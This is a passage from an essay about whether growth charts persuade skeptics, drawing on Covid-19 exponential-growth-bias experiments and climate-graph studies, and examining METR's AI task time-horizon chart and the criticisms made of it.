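The likely explanation is that US deaths were no longer growing exponentially. The curve on the logarithmic chart had flattened because the growth rate had fallen. Deaths rose from 39,014 to 54,256 in the week people had to predict. If they had doubled every three days, as US cases had in late March, they would have reached almost 200,000. A linear axis helps people predict a quantity that rises by roughly the same number each day, because they can extend it with a straight line, while a logarithmic axis helps them predict exponential growth. Anyone choosing between them for an AI chart has to judge which kind of growth comes next, which is partly what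 the chart was supposed to settle.

A short lesson may help with the reading errors. After the first round, Melnik-Leroy and colleagues gave each student two slides of explanation and a chart with more labels, then asked the same questions again. Among computer scientists with the logarithmic axis, the share who read Spain's value correctly rose from 35% to 89%. Among language students, it rose only from 50% to 58%. No group got a second try without the lesson, so some of the gain may have come from the extra labels or from answering the same questions twice. The computer scientists were no better than the language students at the start, though they were more confident.

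### When flattening a trend is sensible

The low guesses treated so far as mistakes may sometimes come from a sensible habit. People commonly flatten a trend when they extend it, so their forecasts are too low for rising trends and too high for falling ones. *Trend Damping* (Harvey and Reimers, 2013), named after this pattern, considers three explanations. People may start from the last data point and not move far enough from it. They may adjust towards the average of the other trends they have seen during the experiment. Or they may have adapted to a world in which trends usually flatten out, so that what looks like an error in the laboratory works well outside it.

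The last explanation has much in its favor. Schonger and Sele list bacteria, epidemics and the adoption of new technologies among their examples of exponential growth, but note in a footnote that most or all of these processes reach limits, so a logistic curve may describe the long run better. US Covid-19 deaths in April 2020 are another example of growth that slowed. Someone who started from the doubling time at the end of March and assumed that growth would slow considerably would have made a better forecast than someone who assumed a constant doubling time.

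Professional forecasters also damp trends on purpose. *How is the weather?*, which applies the technique to blood sugar in hospital patients, explains that it came from inventory management, where forecasts that extended a rising trend at full strength led businesses to order too much. The remedy was to multiply the trend by a damping constant φ, usually a little below 1, once for each period into the future. If sales have been rising by 10 units a month and φ is 0.8, the forecast adds 8 units next month, 6.4 the month after and 5.1 after that. The total increase never exceeds 40 units, however far ahead the forecast runs, whereas it would grow without limit if φ were 1.

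A skeptic who discounts an AI trend may therefore be following a rule that has worked well for them with other trends. But they can't use the rule to work out how much to discount this one or when it will start to flatten. Progress had sped up on most of the measures that Epoch AI examined, so anyone who discounted those trends would have underestimated it.

Sensible caution about real epidemics cannot explain all of the experimental results. The students in Schonger and Sele's experiment who read "26% per day" and those who read "doubles every three days" were forecasting the same outbreak. If caution alone had lowered their answers, it should have affected both groups equally, but the median answers differed by a factor of seventeen. Caution also cannot explain why students in Vilnius who saw the same cases on different axes erred in opposite directions. At least part of the error must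 come from difficulty with the numbers. It is hard to say how much of the rest is good judgment, because caution and difficulty with the numbers can both produce low guesses.

### Whether the charts changed anyone's mind

Newspapers and governments published Covid-19 charts daily in 2020, partly to persuade people that restrictions were necessary. The most direct test of whether such charts persuade people is *Logarithmic versus Linear Visualizations of COVID-19 Cases Do Not Affect Citizens’ Support* (Sevi, Mendoza Aviña and colleagues, 2020). Between 3 and 5 April 2020, the researchers randomly assigned 2,500 Canadians to see no graph, or a graph of Canada's confirmed cases on either a linear or a logarithmic scale. Participants then rated their support for the instruction to stay at home from 0 to 10, and said when they expected the government to let nearly everyone go back to work.

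People who saw the steep linear curve gave much the same answers to both questions as people who saw the gentler logarithmic one and people who saw no graph. Because one group saw no graph, this is evidence about charts in general as well as the choice of axis.

In the experiment by Sevi and colleagues, support was already so high that 54% of participants gave it the full 10 points. This left little room for a graph to raise it, so the result is not evidence that charts never persuade. Sevi and colleagues suggest two explanations but cannot tell which is right. Canadians may already have formed firm opinions about the crisis, or they may have seen so many of these graphs that they learned nothing new from one more. Overfamiliarity would be less of a problem for AI charts, which many people have never seen, but firm opinions could have the same effect on anyone who already has a settled view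 of AI risk.

Romano and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion, writing that changing the axis alone can alter people's policy preferences and level of worry. Their results before statistical adjustment hardly support this. The linear group was slightly more worried about the health crisis, but a difference that large would arise by chance about 8% of the time if the axis had no effect, which is more than researchers usually accept. The two groups barely differed on closing non-essential businesses, when to reopen them, wearing masks, or paying a tax to distribute masks.

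The researchers found clear differences only after adjusting for other variables. The linear group was more worried and wanted businesses to stay closed about two weeks longer, but it was also less supportive of closing them in the first place and less willing to wear masks. Romano and colleagues suggest that people who saw the linear curve expected a long crisis and wanted measures they could sustain. That is possible, but it looks like an explanation made to fit mixed results.

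The adjustments are also a problem because some of the variables, such as how well people understood the graph and what they predicted from it, came from questions that participants answered after seeing the graph. The axis had strongly affected understanding, so comparing only people with equal understanding undoes some of the random assignment. Someone who reads a logarithmic graph correctly is probably more comfortable with numbers than someone who reads a linear graph correctly, and the two may already have had different views on masks. Romano and colleagues cite an experiment by Ryan and Evers, run a week later, as confirming that the axis affects policy preferences, but their own data give stronger evidence about understanding than about attitudes.

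The best evidence that correcting the bias can change attitudes comes from an experiment without a trend graph. In *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020) ran three studies with Americans in the second half of March 2020. In the first, participants guessed the number of US cases on each of the past five days. They underestimated the growth over that period by 46% on average, and conservatives did so more than liberals. Their guesses were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, so they underestimated the growth without consistently underestimating the number of cases.

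In the second study, half the participants first read three sentences about how many people wrongly imagine steady growth when US cases were doubling every three days. These participants gave estimates that curved more and supported social distancing more strongly. But they also learned from the sentences how fast the virus was spreading, which alone might have worried them.

The third study dealt with that problem by giving everyone the same facts, the current number of cases and the doubling time. All participants guessed the number of cases 15 days later, but half first had to guess the number after 3, 6, 9 and 12 days. Their final estimates were 173% higher than those of people who guessed in one go, and they gave more support to social distancing and a lockdown. Since both groups had the same information, the difference came from working through the growth in steps. The effects on support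 were statistically significant in both studies, but not by a wide margin (*p* = 0.019 and 0.024).

A replication, *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures* (Jäckle and Ettensperger, 2021), gives partial support. In November 2020, the researchers gave 124 German students a similar task. Cases had gone from 25,000 to 50,000 in three days, and the students had to estimate the number 15 days later, which is 1.6 million if the doubling continues. The researchers told half of them that the easiest method was to double the number every three days, and gave them space to write down the steps. These students' estimates were 142% higher on average than the others', and they approved more of restrictions on social contact. Approval of closing restaurants, compulsory masks and part-time remote teaching did not clearly differ between the groups.

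Jäckle and Ettensperger also re-examined the American data. They suspect that 10% to 15% of the participants didn't read the questions properly or clicked at random, which would tend to raise the estimates. Their own study had only 124 students, so it could easily have missed small effects on the other three measures. Together, the two papers make it plausible that understanding exponential growth can modestly shift some policy views.

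The results probably differ partly because the researchers varied different things. Sevi and colleagues and Romano and colleagues showed people a chart, which is easy to glance at and ignore. Lammers and colleagues made people produce a large number themselves, or told them that the usual guess is wrong. The timing may have mattered too. The American studies that found an effect took place in the second half of March, when cases were still rising fast and opinions were perhaps less fixed than in April. For AI progress, asking readers to double the current figure a few times might persuade them more than showing them the finished curve.

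All of these researchers used counts of infections or deaths, so anyone who understood how fast the numbers were growing already understood most of the danger. Charts of AI task lengths lack this advantage, because a reader can understand the growth without understanding most of the danger. If Covid-19 graphs barely changed opinions about restrictions, graphs of AI abilities are probably even less effective at changing opinions about catastrophe.

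### Growth that "goes on uninhibited"

In the 1978 experiment, Wagenaar and Timmers asked what value a series would reach "provided that the process goes on uninhibited". Few later researchers stated this condition as openly, but most relied on it. Schonger and Sele stated the growth rate as a fact about the imaginary country. Lammers and colleagues told participants that cases double "and keep doubling". Hutzler and colleagues built a gradual slowdown into their outbreaks, but they still calculated the correct answer from their own growth formula. In each case, a participant who expected people to start avoiding each other, and infections to slow as a result, would have appeared to have exponential growth bias.

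That is reasonable in a test of arithmetic, but it doesn't fit an argument about AI, because whether the growth will continue is one of the main things skeptics dispute. A better explanation of exponential growth wouldn't persuade someone who can calculate the doublings correctly but doesn't believe they will last.

A researcher could tell the two kinds of doubter apart by asking people what the value will be in three years if the trend continues and, separately, how likely the trend is to continue. People who get the first question wrong have the bias, and clearer wording or a different axis might help them. People who get it right but think the trend is unlikely to continue need evidence about what drives it. None of the Covid-19 experiments included both questions, so they can't show how many people of each kind there were, even for Covid-19.

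Covid-19 was also an easier case than AI. Each infected person infects others, so infections should grow exponentially until people change their behavior or become immune. The size of the population also sets an obvious ceiling. There is no equally simple reason to expect AI's abilities to keep doubling, and no ceiling that both sides accept. Popular essays compare the present state of AI with the first weeks of the pandemic, but epidemiologists understood in advance the mechanism behind the pandemic's curve. Schonger and Sele warn against treating all growth as either linear or exponential, and recommend that students compare several kinds of curve, including the logistic, before choosing one.

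## Climate graphs shown to people who doubt climate change

Climate researchers have more often sought out people likely to doubt climate change, and shown them a graph of the trend they doubt, than Covid-19 researchers did with their own subject. Most of the Covid-19 experiments tested students or the general public, and many participants already supported restrictions. The climate experiments are therefore the closest well-studied parallel to showing skeptics a graph of AI progress.

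The results depend heavily on what the researchers asked afterwards. Someone can learn from a graph that the planet has warmed and still think the cause is natural, the danger is small or a carbon tax is pointless.

### A temperature graph shown to Republicans

Nyhan and Reifler (2017) report the most direct test in *The roles of information deficits and identity threat*. In the summer of 2011, the two political scientists recruited 359 Americans, nearly all Republicans, from an online panel. About a third saw a line graph, adapted from NASA, of average global temperatures from 1940 to 2010. Another third read a paragraph about the same data, which said temperatures had risen by about 0.5°C over the previous three decades. The rest saw neither.

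Everyone then answered two questions. The first was whether temperatures had gone up, stayed about the same or gone down in the last thirty years. The second was whether global warming is an unproven theory, a proven fact with mostly natural causes, or a proven fact caused mostly by emissions from cars and industry.

| Group | Said temperatures had not risen: no information | Same answer: graph | Called global warming an unproven theory: no information | Same answer: graph |
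|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong Republicans | 35% | 12% | 50% | 48% |
| Other Republicans | 49% | 10% | 65% | 41% |

The graph greatly reduced the share who got the trend wrong. The paragraph had no clear effect, even though it contained the answer and people spent about as long on it as on the graph. But Nyhan and Reifler asked the question soon after showing the graph and did not check whether the effect lasted.

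The results on the second question are weaker. Among Republicans who did not identify strongly with the party, the share calling global warming an unproven theory fell by 24 percentage points, although the graph contained nothing about causes. Among strong Republicans, the share hardly changed. This difference is weak evidence that committed partisans accept the data but reject the conclusion, because each figure in the table is an estimate from only about 30 people, and the researchers could not rule out that the graph affected both groups equally. The strong Republicans were also less likely to be wrong in the first place, which is odd if party loyalty was the main cause of the errors. On this question, the graph did not do measurably better than the paragraph.

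Nyhan and Reifler also tested whether people reject facts that threaten their self-image. Before seeing climate information, about half the participants wrote about a time when a value they cared about made them feel good about themselves. The others listed what they had recently eaten. Psychologists call the first exercise self-affirmation, and earlier research suggested that it makes unwelcome facts easier to accept.

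The self-affirmation exercise may have made the graph more persuasive to strong Republicans. Of those who did the exercise and saw the graph, 33% called global warming an unproven theory, compared with 48% of those who only saw the graph. But the exercise seemed to make the graph less persuasive to other Republicans. Nyhan and Reifler cite three other researchers who found that self-affirmation did little to reduce polarization, misperceptions or the avoidance of opposing views. So there is little reason to expect that reassuring skeptics about themselves would make a graph more persuasive.

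Graphs also corrected people whose politics leaned the other way. In an earlier experiment, Nyhan and Reifler showed Americans a graph of insurgent attacks in Iraq, which had fallen sharply after the US sent more troops in 2007. People who wanted to withdraw from Iraq had some reason to doubt that the extra troops had helped. Among them, 56% of those who didn't see the graph said attacks had not fallen, compared with 33% of those who did.

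### Extending a line that ends in the wrong direction

The Republicans in that study only had to say what temperatures had already done. Someone who argues from an AI graph usually wants people to extend the line as well. In *Social learning and partisan bias in the interpretation of climate trends*, Guilbeault, Becker and Centola (2018) tested this with a NASA graph of Arctic sea ice. Ice had declined over three decades, but the last point was higher than the one before. *How seeing a political logo can impair your understanding of facts* (Akpan, 2018) explains that 2012 had set a record low and 2013 was still the sixth-lowest year on record. The *Daily Mail* and Fox News nevertheless reported a 60% increase in ice.

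Guilbeault and colleagues recruited 2,400 people online, half of them self-described liberals and half conservatives, and asked them to forecast the amount of ice in 2025. More accurate forecasts earned more money. Counting some extra trials, they found that 74% of liberals and 61% of conservatives correctly forecast at the first attempt that the amount would be lower than at the last point on the graph.

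The payments make it less likely that conservatives were just giving the answer that suited their side. But a quarter of liberals also got the direction wrong. If the graph would mislead a quarter of readers whatever their politics, about two-thirds of the conservatives' errors had nothing to do with ideology. The remaining errors weren't necessarily irrational. Someone who already believed that the ice was stable had a reason to give more weight to the rise at the end of the graph, even if that belief was wrong.

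People with different politics may look at different parts of the same graph. *Motivated Attention in Climate Change Perception and Action* reports an experiment in which liberals tended to look more at the rising part of a temperature curve than at the flat part, and estimated a larger temperature change than conservatives did. Liberals who looked more at the rising part also gave higher estimates, but this did not happen with a politically neutral curve. The researchers call their evidence preliminary. If it holds up, people worried about AI may read AI charts as selectively as skeptics do.

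Guilbeault and colleagues then tested whether people would correct each other. They put 20 liberals and 20 conservatives in each network and twice showed each member the average forecast of four others before letting them revise their own. Sloane reports in *Can Social Media Networks Reduce Political Polarization on Climate Change?*, a University of Pennsylvania article, that 88% of conservatives and 86% of liberals in the anonymous networks ended up forecasting the right direction. In the control groups, where people could revise their forecasts but saw nobody else's, Guilbeault and colleagues found an improvement of only about 3 percentage points among conservatives and 5 among liberals.

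The mix of views seems to have mattered for conservatives. In five extra trials with anonymous, all-conservative networks, 71% had the direction right at the end. Liberals did about as well among themselves as in mixed networks.

Participants in other networks saw political cues, either the ideology of the people whose average they were reading or a Democratic donkey and a Republican elephant at the bottom of the screen. Centola told Sloane that with these cues, the improvements "vanished completely".

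The supplementary results are less dramatic. The average distance between conservatives' forecasts and NASA's projection of 4.04 million square kilometers fell by 0.57 million in the anonymous networks, 0.57 million when people saw each other's ideology, 0.56 million when they saw the party logos, and 0.33 million in the control groups. The advantage over the control groups was clear only for the anonymous networks, and only barely. The researchers also ran the three kinds of network in different periods, each with its own control groups. So party symbols may have stopped some conservatives from changing the direction of their forecast, but it is hard to believe that they stopped people from learning from each other altogether.

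Centola also told Sloane that new scientific information does not change people's minds, because they can always interpret it to match their beliefs. That claim is too strong, since many Republicans in Nyhan and Reifler's experiment gave the right answer after seeing a graph. Centola's own participants were correcting their reading of one graph, and his team could not identify any long-term effect on their beliefs about climate change.

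### People can accept the data and keep their attitude

Neither the temperature graph nor the sea-ice graph came with questions about danger or policy. The information scientist Anshul Pandey and colleagues measured attitudes in a 2014 experiment, but on three topics other than climate. They gave people statistical evidence in either charts or tables. They hypothesized that the charts would be more persuasive, according to *The Persuasive Power of Data Visualization*, a class presentation on the experiment by Fratamico (2014).

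According to Markant, Rogha and colleagues (2023) in *When do data visualizations persuade?*, Pandey and colleagues found that people without strong prior views changed their attitudes more, and that within this group charts worked better than tables. *Blinded with Science or Informed by Charts?*, a replication study of other research on charts, calls this solid evidence that charts can persuade in some contexts. But it notes that Pandey and colleagues did not know whether the charts conveyed more information or people just found the format more convincing.

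This result is discouraging for anyone who hopes to persuade skeptics of AI risk with a chart. The people most likely to change their minds are those who haven't thought much about the question, rather than the skeptics who write rebuttals.

Markant and colleagues showed online participants six scatterplots of real data about Covid-19 vaccination and six about labor unions. Before and after seeing them, participants said how strongly they thought two quantities were related, such as vaccination rates and death rates, and how much they supported or opposed vaccination or union membership. Their beliefs about the relationships moved towards the data, though less so if they had strong attitudes that the data contradicted. Their attitudes to vaccination and unions showed little sign of changing.

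Markant and colleagues explain that people base attitudes on values and identity as well as factual beliefs. Someone who sees vaccine mandates as an intrusion on liberty can accept that vaccines prevent deaths and still oppose the mandates.

Some of the scatterplots also showed the uncertainty around the trend line, and these seemed to persuade people with opposing attitudes even less. Honest chart-makers should still show their uncertainty, even if it makes the chart less persuasive.

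Another experiment casts some doubt on the idea, from the Covid-19 research, that people might find a trend more convincing if they worked out the numbers themselves. In a study by Heyer and colleagues, described by Markant and colleagues, some participants predicted the data before seeing them, but this made no significant difference to how much their attitudes changed. Lammers and colleagues' participants had to work through exponential growth step by step, so the two results may both be right, but making people guess first is not a reliable way to persuade them.

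Climate experiments that used words instead of graphs found a similar gap between belief and action. *The Effect of Information Provision on Public Consensus about Climate Change* reports that information about the scientific consensus shifted beliefs in the short run but did not increase support for policy action or donations to climate causes.

*Divergence between predicted and actual perception of climate information* describes an experiment with 935 climate skeptics. Most read a newspaper article about climate change, and the rest read an unrelated article. The climate articles raised belief in the urgency of climate change by 0.23 standard deviations, enough to move a typical skeptic from the 50th to about the 59th percentile of the group. An index that combined beliefs with policy support, actions and donations rose by only 0.07 standard deviations, and most of that rise came from the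 change in beliefs. So reading something that addresses the danger directly can make skeptics a little more worried, at least for a while.

Liberals and conservatives do not always respond differently to attempts to change their climate views. *The differential impact of climate interventions along the political divide* tested 11 interventions on 51,224 people in 60 countries and found no significant difference between the two groups in how much the interventions changed their belief in climate change.

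### How far the comparison with AI holds

Jacob Steinhardt's comparison of METR's chart to the Keeling Curve works better for the regularity of the trend than for the measurements. Nyhan and Reifler's graph combined temperature records from four institutions, which rose and fell almost together, and a degree means the same thing in each record. Researchers still disagree about what AI benchmarks measure, so skeptics have a reasonable basis for rejecting an AI trend, which people shown the temperature graph did not have. An AI graph will therefore probably correct fewer people about the trend than the temperature graph did.

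Climate skeptics and AI skeptics also dispute different things. Between a third and a half of Nyhan and Reifler's participants who weren't shown the graph denied that temperatures had risen, which is a factual error the graph could correct. Some people still think that AI has stopped improving, and a graph might change their minds. But Narayanan and Kapoor already accept that AI may keep advancing rapidly. Their nearest equivalent in the climate debate is someone who agrees that the world is warming but expects people to adapt without much trouble, and that person would learn nothing new from a temperature graph.

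The sea-ice experiment is a better guide to what happens when people extend a trend. If the newest AI model on a chart falls below the line, some readers will probably think the trend has changed, as many people did with the 2013 ice measurement. A single model far above the line could just as easily make people expect too much.

The effect of political parties is harder to judge. Climate change became a far more partisan issue in the United States while the evidence was accumulating. The Breakthrough Institute cites Gallup polls in which the gap between the shares of Democrats and Republicans who worried a great deal about climate change grew from 14 percentage points in 2000 to 49 in 2017. *Climate Change in the American Mind* cites Pew polls in which the share of Democrats who ranked climate change as a top government priority rose by 27 percentage points between 2010 and 2018, and the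 share of Republicans by 7. Seventeen more years of temperature data did not bring the parties together, although nobody can tell from polls what would have happened without the graphs.

If views on AI risk follow party less closely than views on climate do, a graph of AI progress should meet less of this kind of resistance. But the partisan gap on climate was also fairly small in 2000, so even if the gap on AI is small today, it could grow. If politicians from only one party come to rely on these graphs, voters in the other party may start to see them as a partisan argument.

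Reputation could matter as well as party loyalty. A researcher who has argued for years that AI is overhyped has a reputation to protect, as does one who has spent years predicting catastrophe. The climate experiments tested members of the public, who could change their answer to a survey question without anyone noticing.

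## METR's time-horizon chart

METR had to create a unit before it could draw a trend, whereas the temperature graph in Nyhan and Reifler's experiment used one that was already widely accepted. Most of the arguments about METR's chart are about its unit.

### How METR makes the chart

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which uses 170 tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, identifying which of four files is a shell script, takes a person about three seconds. Writing a program to convert data from one format to another takes about an hour. One of the eight-hour tasks is to make a program for testing trading strategies run thirty times faster.

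METR paid skilled professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they could. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours, whereas the ordinary average is two and a half. The researchers had no human times for 21 of the tasks, so they estimated those lengths themselves.

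Then AI agents, which are models with software tools that let them act on a computer, attempted each task about eight times. A program scored the attempts, and the researchers counted each one as a success or a failure. For each model, they fitted a logistic curve to the results:

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)<sup>*β*</sup>)

Here *p* is the probability of success, *t* is the time the task takes a human, and *h* and *β* are the values that best fit that model's results. When *t* equals *h*, *p* is one half, so *h* is the model's 50% time horizon. A larger *β* means *p* falls more sharply as tasks get longer.

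Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of one hour and succeeds on 80% of 12-minute tasks. On the curve, making a one-hour task five times longer lowers the success rate as much as making it five times shorter raises it, so the model has a 20% chance on five-hour tasks. This fivefold gap is fairly typical, since the 80% horizons in the original data were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons.

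The last step is to plot each model's horizon on a logarithmic axis against its release date and fit a straight line. The horizons ran from 2 seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, which is nearly twelve doublings in about six years. Kwa and colleagues estimated the doubling time at 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

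Nguyen and Fithian point out that release dates play no part in estimating the horizons. The straight line therefore reflects steady growth in the results and is not built into the method.

In January 2026, METR (2026) released a second version with 228 tasks, including more long ones. It re-estimated the horizons of 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, and most of the new values fell within the old confidence intervals. The recent trend looked steeper, though, with horizons doubling every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. In March, METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake, lowering its estimates for recent models by up to 20%.

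### Why the chart caught on

Older benchmarks gave a percentage score on a fixed test, and each test soon became too easy. *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* explains that this made forecasting difficult, because nobody could predict how the AI systems of 2027 would score on tests hard enough for them when those tests hadn't been written yet. METR converted scores into hours of human work, which let it put a model that could barely write a coherent paragraph on the same scale as one that wrote complex programs. Most people also have some idea of what an hour's work is, but not of what a benchmark score of 62% means.

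The chart's other attraction was the regularity of its trend line. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), by the philosopher Toby Ord, suggests that such a clear trend is a sign that METR is measuring something real. Beth Barnes, METR's chief executive, said the researchers were surprised by "such a clear trend and such a straight line", according to The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?*, a reprint of an April 2026 *New York Times* article.

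The chart reached people who had never read a paper on AI. Witkin quotes Zhengdong Wang, a Google DeepMind engineer, describing it as many people's first introduction to the case that AI will be a big deal. Fox calls it a key reference for the International AI Safety Report. By February 2026 the chart was in broadcast news, and Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) reported that the whole tech world sometimes seemed to be waiting for the next update.

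As the chart spread, people stopped paying attention to its caveats. *The Most Important Chart in AI Is Also the Most Misunderstood* (Thompson, 2026) says that a measure becomes less precise as it turns into a popular meme. It quotes Sydney Von Arx of METR, who told *MIT Technology Review* that people were reading too much into the graph in several ways.

### What the hours measure

A five-hour time horizon refers to tasks that would take a human five hours. An AI agent that succeeds on such a task usually finishes several times faster. The most common mistake is to think that a model with a five-hour time horizon can work alone for five hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page that hosts the chart, addresses this mistake first in its list of frequently asked questions.

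An agent can also keep working for much longer than its time horizon. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic was saying by late 2025 that Claude could work on its own for more than 30 hours. METR's highest time-horizon estimate for any Claude model at the time was under five hours.

Even careful writers make the mistaken reading. The *New York Times* article correctly explains that METR records how long a human takes, but it introduces the chart as a way to find out how long agents "could work before getting stuck". It also says that agents complete tasks of the given length "reliably", although the headline figure is the task length at which they succeed about half the time.

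These mistakes probably make the chart less persuasive to some skeptics. Someone who has watched a coding agent go wrong after ten minutes will find the chart absurd if they take it to mean that agents can work unsupervised for five hours.

The 50% success rate is easy to misread too. It could mean that the model can do half of all tasks of that length, or that it has an even chance on each. METR says the truth is somewhere in between. OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

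The people METR timed were skilled but new to each problem. When Kwa and colleagues tried tasks from METR's own codebase, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the staff who maintained it. METR therefore recommends thinking of a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or a freelancer two hours.

### Claude Opus 4.5 and its error bars

In December 2025, METR added Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to the chart, with a 50% time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR gets these intervals by bootstrapping, which means drawing thousands of random samples from its own tasks and results, recalculating the horizon each time, and taking the range that covers the middle 95% of the recalculated horizons.

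Thomas Kwa replied to critics and enthusiasts in a METR note in January 2026. He wrote that he had no idea whether Claude's true horizon was 3.5 or 6.5 hours, and that it made little sense to care whether a new model was 10% or 20% above the previous best.

The top of Claude's interval is about eleven times the bottom. That is three and a half doublings, or about two years of progress at one doubling every seven months. So a single new point can hardly show whether AI is ahead of the trend or behind it, although people online often treat each one as news.

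The slope of the line is more certain than any point on it, because a set of tasks that is unusually easy for AI raises every model's horizon together. This is why Kwa says the most important things to estimate were the long-run doubling time and the date when the trend would reach a month of work.

METR later added tasks and corrected its fitting. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the values in METR's data file as of October 2026:

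| Model | 50% horizon (95% interval) | 80% horizon (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4.9 hours (2.7 to 10.4) | 49 minutes (21 to 105) |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 5.9 hours (3.3 to 13.6) | 66 minutes (32 to 132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12.0 hours (5.3 to 60.6) | 70 minutes (27 to 170) |

The 50% horizon doubled from GPT-5.2 to Claude Opus 4.6, but the 80% horizon hardly changed, so enthusiasts and skeptics could each quote the figure that supports their view. Kwa warns against reading much into the difference, because the logistic curve has only two adjustable numbers. If a model gets better at very hard tasks, the fitted curve becomes flatter, which can lower the model's 80% horizon even if it did no worse on easier tasks.

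Many jobs need far more than 80% reliability. Ho (2025), in *Where's my ten minute AGI?*, extended the curve for a model with a one-hour horizon and found that the model would reach 99% success only on tasks of less than a minute. He acknowledges that this is a rough guess. Kwa estimates that to measure a 99% horizon, METR would need about 300 very different tasks of each length, and far fewer than 1% of those tasks could contain errors.

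### Marcus and Davis on the vertical axis

Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis criticized the chart in 2025, soon after METR added o3. They admired the tasks and said METR had done some of the work with exemplary care, but they thought the vertical axis made little sense.

The time it takes to count the words in a passage or answer a question depends on the length of the passage or the question asked. Marcus and Davis argued that someone could probably assemble two reasonable sets of such tasks, one taking people 30 seconds on average and the other 20 minutes, with GPT-4 getting half of each set right. If so, the 4-minute time horizon METR gave GPT-4 was arbitrary. Marcus and Davis also asked where songwriting should go on the axis, since Bob Dylan wrote some songs in an afternoon and Leonard Cohen spent years on "Hallelujah".

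METR concedes much of this. Kwa says that time horizons differ between kinds of work by orders of magnitude. They are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks done on a computer by looking at the screen, and one Claude model's horizon for making coffee in the real world is about two minutes. Ho gives chess as an example in the other direction, since a similar chart would have given computers horizons of hours or days in the early 1990s.

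METR argues in its defense that other domains show a similar trend at different levels. But Kwa wrote in a comment under Ho's essay that the rate of growth varies significantly too.

METR has a better answer on software. Human time predicts which tasks AI systems fail, so it is not an arbitrary measure of difficulty. In the original study, it accounted for about 80% of the variation in average success rates between tasks.

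Nguyen and Fithian found that for tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes, human time barely predicts how difficult a task is for AI. Above 30 minutes, difficulty for AI again rose fairly steadily with task length. A model therefore needs to improve much less to go from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look identical on the chart. GPT-4's 4 minutes falls in the 2-to-30-minute range, so Marcus and Davis had picked an example from the least reliable part of the scale.

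Outside software, the time a task takes humans predicts AI success less reliably. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's own finding that human time was a poor predictor of AI success at understanding videos, and a study by Mertens and colleagues that found the same for a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

Lewis (2026) takes the objection further in *General capability*, arguing that no measure of AI has a unit that always stands for the same amount of improvement, whereas a degree Celsius is the same amount of heating anywhere on a thermometer. If he is right, we can say that a particular measure of AI is improving exponentially, but not that AI in general is. This is a good reason to reject claims that AI becomes "twice as good" every few months, but not to reject narrower predictions, such as that AI will be able to do software tasks that take a new hire a week.

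### Witkin on the tasks and the timings

Witkin's criticism circulated widely in January 2026. He pointed out that METR's tasks differ from real work in ways METR had itself listed. A program can score every METR task, no other people or agents are involved, few tasks punish a single mistake, and nothing changes unless the AI changes it. Kwa and colleagues had scored their longer tasks on 16 such differences, which they called "messiness". No model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half, and Witkin thought this should have been the headline result.

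METR again replies by pointing to the slope, since success rates rose at a similar pace on the messier and less messy halves of the tasks, even though models did worse on the messier half. That half also showed no sign of a plateau. If that holds for real work, messiness delays each milestone but doesn't stop progress. The models in that comparison date from early 2025 or before, so the 30% figure doesn't show what current models can do.

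Kwa adds a reason to think that tests like METR's will always somewhat overstate AI's real-world ability. If a program can score a task, AI companies can train models on tasks like it, and they do so on a large scale. To avoid this, METR would have to write more realistic tasks than the companies use in training, which he says is hard.

Witkin also objected to how METR timed people. The study used 286 successful timings of the longer tasks, or about three per task. METR recruited participants mainly through its staff's professional contacts and paid them by the hour, with bonuses for succeeding and for being the fastest. Witkin argued that the average participant would still earn more by going slowly. He also estimated that about a third of the task groups he could identify had public solutions, which models might have memorized.

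He is right that three timings per task is very few, and METR has not really solved this problem. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of the task lengths in the larger 2026 set are expert estimates, because METR had no valid timings for those tasks. Kwa accepts that top engineers would be faster than the people METR timed, but he notes that some of METR's choices made the times shorter. Counting people who gave up after several hours would have made them longer, and using an ordinary average instead of a geometric one would have added about 25% to them.

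Such errors matter only if they change the slope. Witkin thinks they do, because experts might save a lot of time on long tasks and very little on short ones. Kwa replies that the longest tasks are roughly 10,000 times as long as the shortest, so even an error that grows with task length would not change the doubling time much.

An example suggests that Kwa is mostly right. Suppose METR's times are correct for the shortest tasks but ten times too long for the longest, with the error growing steadily in between. The true lengths would span a factor of 1,000 instead of 10,000, and each doubling on the chart would be only three-quarters of a real one. Even with an error this large, growth would still be exponential, with a doubling time of a little over nine months instead of seven.

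A skeptic has better grounds for doubting the recent doubling time of three or four months than the original seven. Most of the longer tasks have no human timings, as Kwa's colleague Tom Cunningham pointed out to him, and recent models differ from each other mainly on those tasks. If METR has misjudged how long these tasks take people, it could be wrong about how much progress accelerated in 2025.

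### Developers who were slower with AI

METR also produced one of the skeptics' favorite results, a randomized trial published in 2025 that measured how quickly experienced developers worked with and without AI tools. The developers thought the tools had made them about 20% faster, but their work had actually taken 19% longer. According to The Star, AI skeptics seized on the trial as proof that the revolution in AI coding was mostly hype.

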